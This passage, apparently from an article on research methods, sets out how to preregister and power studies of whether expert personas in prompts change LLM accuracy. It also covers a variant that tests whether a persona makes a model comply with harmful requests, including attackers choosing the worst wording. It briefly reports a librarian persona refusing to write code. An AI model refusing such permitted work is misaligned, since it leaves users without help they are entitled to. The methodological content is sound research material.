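**Controls.** The empty system prompt is the main control because it is what a user would otherwise use. The researchers have to make sure their software doesn't fill it with "You are a helpful assistant". The other two controls help show whether a gain comes from naming the field or from using any expert persona at all.

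To check that the persona took hold, the teams have each model explain 200 topics with and without an expert persona, in separate conversations. A judge who can't see the prompts guesses which explanation in each pair came from the expert. The teams might require 120 correct guesses out of 200, which would rarely happen by chance. If a model falls short, finding no effect on accuracy would still matter to users, who would see no effect either, but it would be a poor test of the theory that acting as an expert improves recall.

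The researchers keep every model in the main analysis even if it fails this check. Dropping models afterwards would create the same problem as separating out the students who suspected a link in the professor experiment.

The researchers also need to know that the test can detect a gain. Shanks and colleagues checked this by paying some people for correct answers. The persona researchers could check it by adding a sentence that states the relevant fact to each of 500 extra questions. If accuracy doesn't rise sharply, something is wrong with the questions or the scoring.

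**Blind scoring.** Both prompts let the model reason in writing and ask for a short answer on the last line. A program keeps only that line, shuffles all the answers and passes them to an LLM judge, each with its question and the correct answer. This keeps the judge from rewarding an answer for sounding expert. Technical errors get one retry, after which refusals and missing answers count as wrong. Two people score 500 answers from each condition without knowing which prompt produced them, to check whether the judge makes more mistakes in one condition than the other.

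The teams also commit to one program for extracting answers before they see any results. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026), changing only the extraction rule for one model's answers to a maths test raised the model's score from 23.2% to 56.6%.

**Main analysis.** The analyst makes a paired comparison, using a standard error that accounts for questions sharing a wording. The analyst also reports other defensible analyses in a multiverse analysis, but these can't change the study's conclusion.

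The team doesn't look at the persona effect until all the answers are in. If it checked after every 1,000 questions and stopped at the first significant result, its chance of a false positive would be about 19% instead of 5%. It can safely use a pilot to set the sample size, as long as it bases the size on how often the two prompts' answers differ, ignores which prompt did better, and leaves the pilot data out of the final result.

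### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

A non-significant result can't show that a persona has no effect, but researchers often read it that way. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result.

An equivalence test addresses this by checking whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. The researcher first sets the smallest effect that matters, here 1 percentage point, and then runs two one-sided tests, one against a gain of 1 point or more and the other against a loss of 1 point or more. If both are ruled out at the 5% level, the researcher concludes that any effect is smaller than 1 point.

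This is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval to lie between −1 and 1. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the two tests each exclude 5% at opposite ends, or 10% in total.

Choosing a margin of 1 point is a judgement, because some users would care about one more or one fewer correct answer per hundred questions and others would not. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, see no universal rule for this choice and ask researchers to state and justify theirs, but many don't. In Singh's preregistered audit of 16 claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original, none had stated a margin in advance.

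The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on each side of the estimate. If the true effect is zero, 80% of estimates will fall within 1.282 standard errors of zero. For 80% power, the sample must therefore be large enough that the 1-point margin equals 1.645 + 1.282 = 2.927 standard errors.

If answers differ on a share d of the questions, the standard error is about √(d/n). Solving for n gives

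n = 2.927² × d / margin²

With 10% disagreement and a margin of 1 point, this is 8.57 × 0.10 / 0.0001, or about 8,600 questions. A margin of 2 points would need about 2,100, and a margin of half a point would need about 34,000.

Singh's formula uses 0.842 instead of 1.282, which gives about 6,200 questions. That is too few, because an estimate can miss the margin by being too high or too low. The power would be about 60% instead of the intended 80%.

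The figure of 8,600 also holds only if the true effect is exactly zero. If the persona added half a point, a study of that size would have only about a 42% chance of ruling out a meaningful effect. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 24,700 questions.

Differences between wordings also add uncertainty. If the true effects of different wordings have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, as in the hypothetical physics example, a study with 100 wordings needs about 9,800 questions, so the design has 10,000. With 40 wordings, it would need about 12,400.

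With these numbers, the standard error for each model is about 0.34 points. The two teams write down four possible verdicts before the study begins:

- **No meaningful effect:** the 90% interval lies entirely between −1 and 1.
- **Help:** the 95% interval lies entirely above zero, and the 90% interval extends beyond 1.
- **Harm:** the 95% interval lies entirely below zero, and the 90% interval extends beyond −1.
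- **Undecided:** anything else.

The table applies these rules to four hypothetical results.

| Estimated effect (points) | 90% interval | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1.4 | 0.84 to 1.96 | 0.73 to 2.07 | Help |
| +0.6 | 0.04 to 1.16 | −0.07 to 1.27 | Undecided |
| +0.2 | −0.36 to 0.76 | −0.47 to 0.87 | No meaningful effect |
| −1.1 | −1.66 to −0.54 | −1.77 to −0.43 | Harm |

A very large study could find a gain of 0.4 points that is significantly above zero but smaller than the margin. Under these rules, the verdict would be "no meaningful effect", although the gain is real. A verdict of "help" means that a gain exists and may be large enough to matter. To claim a gain of at least 1 point, the researchers would need the whole 90% interval to lie above 1.

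The teams base the main verdict on the average across the six models, but they also publish a verdict for each model, because an average near zero could result from gains in three models and losses in the other three.

### A variant for safety claims

A margin of 1 point would be dangerous in a safety study. Suppose a model helps with 1 in 1,000 harmful requests without a persona and 10 in 1,000 with one. The persona effect is 0.9 points, so a large enough study would find "no meaningful effect" even though failures had become ten times as common.

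For example, researchers might test the claim that a company's persona does not make its model more likely to comply with harmful requests. They might set the margin at one extra failure per 1,000 requests. Only an increase would count against the claim, so they need one test instead of two, and the claim passes if the upper end of the 90% interval is below the margin.

If the model fails on 1 in 1,000 requests with each prompt, but never on the same request with both, outcomes differ on 0.2% of requests. The study then needs about 12,400 requests for 80% power. Singh's smaller constant is correct here because an estimate can miss on only one side. But with about a dozen failures per prompt, bell-curve formulas are unreliable, so the final analysis should use an exact method.

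A model that never fails in testing may still fail later. If it has no failures in n independent requests, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, so ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 requests without a failure. The requests have to be different, because sending the same one 3,000 times measures only the risk from that request.

People should check the judge's scoring by reading every answer it flags as harmful and a random sample of the rest, since a judge that misses half the failures would halve the apparent risk. The study also needs harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, to measure false refusals.

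Averaging over wordings makes less sense in a safety study, because an attacker can choose the worst one. A company that uses a single fixed persona can test that persona. If users can write their own, researchers should look for the wording with the highest failure rate and then measure that rate again on new requests. An "undecided" result should also mean that the company has not yet shown the persona to be safe.

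### When the model no longer exists

A direct replication of a persona study needs the same model, but companies retire models. Vaccaro notes that a model's behaviour may also change under the same version name. The design above includes two open models because other researchers can save the weights and repeat the test years later. For the commercial models, the researchers should at least keep every prompt and reply so that others can rescore the replies.

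Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose using the rapid turnover by preregistering a study and running it on the first eligible model released afterwards, since nobody can tune a prompt to a model that doesn't exist yet. In their data, a researcher who registered on a random day would have waited a median of 10.3 days. After their own registration in March 2026, all four companies released an eligible model within 55 days.

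They tested the idea on tasks with no real effect, such as deciding which of two days' food had fewer calories when neither day was lower on average. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings to see which produced a false effect, then checked whether the same combination produced one on the next model. In the food task, 32 of 44 false effects (72.7%) disappeared on the next model. In the preregistered test, 6 of the 7 false effects across both tasks disappeared.

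This is less impressive than it looks, because the threshold for a false effect was low. In the food task, a combination counted as producing one if the model chose the second day in at least 53 of 100 cases. A fair coin tossed 100 times lands heads 53 or more times about 31% of the time, so if the model had been choosing at random, about 69% of these effects would have failed to recur. Testing the old model on new questions might have exposed many of the same false effects.

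A persona effect that disappears on a new model could still be real on the original one, so researchers should test both models on new questions. If the gain appears only on the original model, the model moderates the effect. If it appears on neither, the original result was probably a false positive.

### Leaked questions, cost and freedom to explore

Public benchmarks often end up in training data. A model that has memorized a question will probably answer it correctly with any prompt, so a persona cannot improve the answer. The design therefore uses new questions about facts that were well documented before the models were trained, since no persona can supply a fact that was missing from the training data.

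The neutral team keeps the questions private until the study ends, but publishes a digital fingerprint of the file at registration so it can later prove that nobody changed it. Companies will still see the questions when their models answer them, so a later replication on commercial models should use new questions written by the same rules.

The main constraint is probably people's time. Testing four types of prompt on six models with 10,000 questions requires 240,000 answers, which would cost $2,400 at an assumed cent each. Writing and checking the questions could take months. Horton and colleagues have argued that preregistration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes it more necessary, because a researcher can try hundreds of versions without anyone knowing. Vaccaro's argument is stronger for any result that researchers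 want others to rely on, although few people need a Registered Report to choose a prompt for their own work.

Other researchers object to the implied distrust. In Scientific American's *What's Next for Psychology's Embattled Field of Social Priming*, first published in 2019, Bargh said that preregistration "always struck me as an insult" and compared it to wearing an ankle bracelet. But preregistration need not imply suspicion of fraud. Honest researchers also let their data influence how they analyze it, usually without noticing, and preregistration prevents this.

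BMC Biology's *Registered Reports* accepts unplanned analyses and chance findings alongside registered analyses. This addresses a more serious worry, that fixed plans could discourage discoveries. Vaccaro also allows plans with several stages, in which researchers use a pilot's results and a rule set in advance to choose the next step. For example, they switch to harder questions from a reserve if accuracy in the pilot is above 90%.

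The librarian persona's refusals to write code were an unplanned finding. To test it, Salomon and colleagues propose preregistering the definitions and trying several non-engineering personas on several models.
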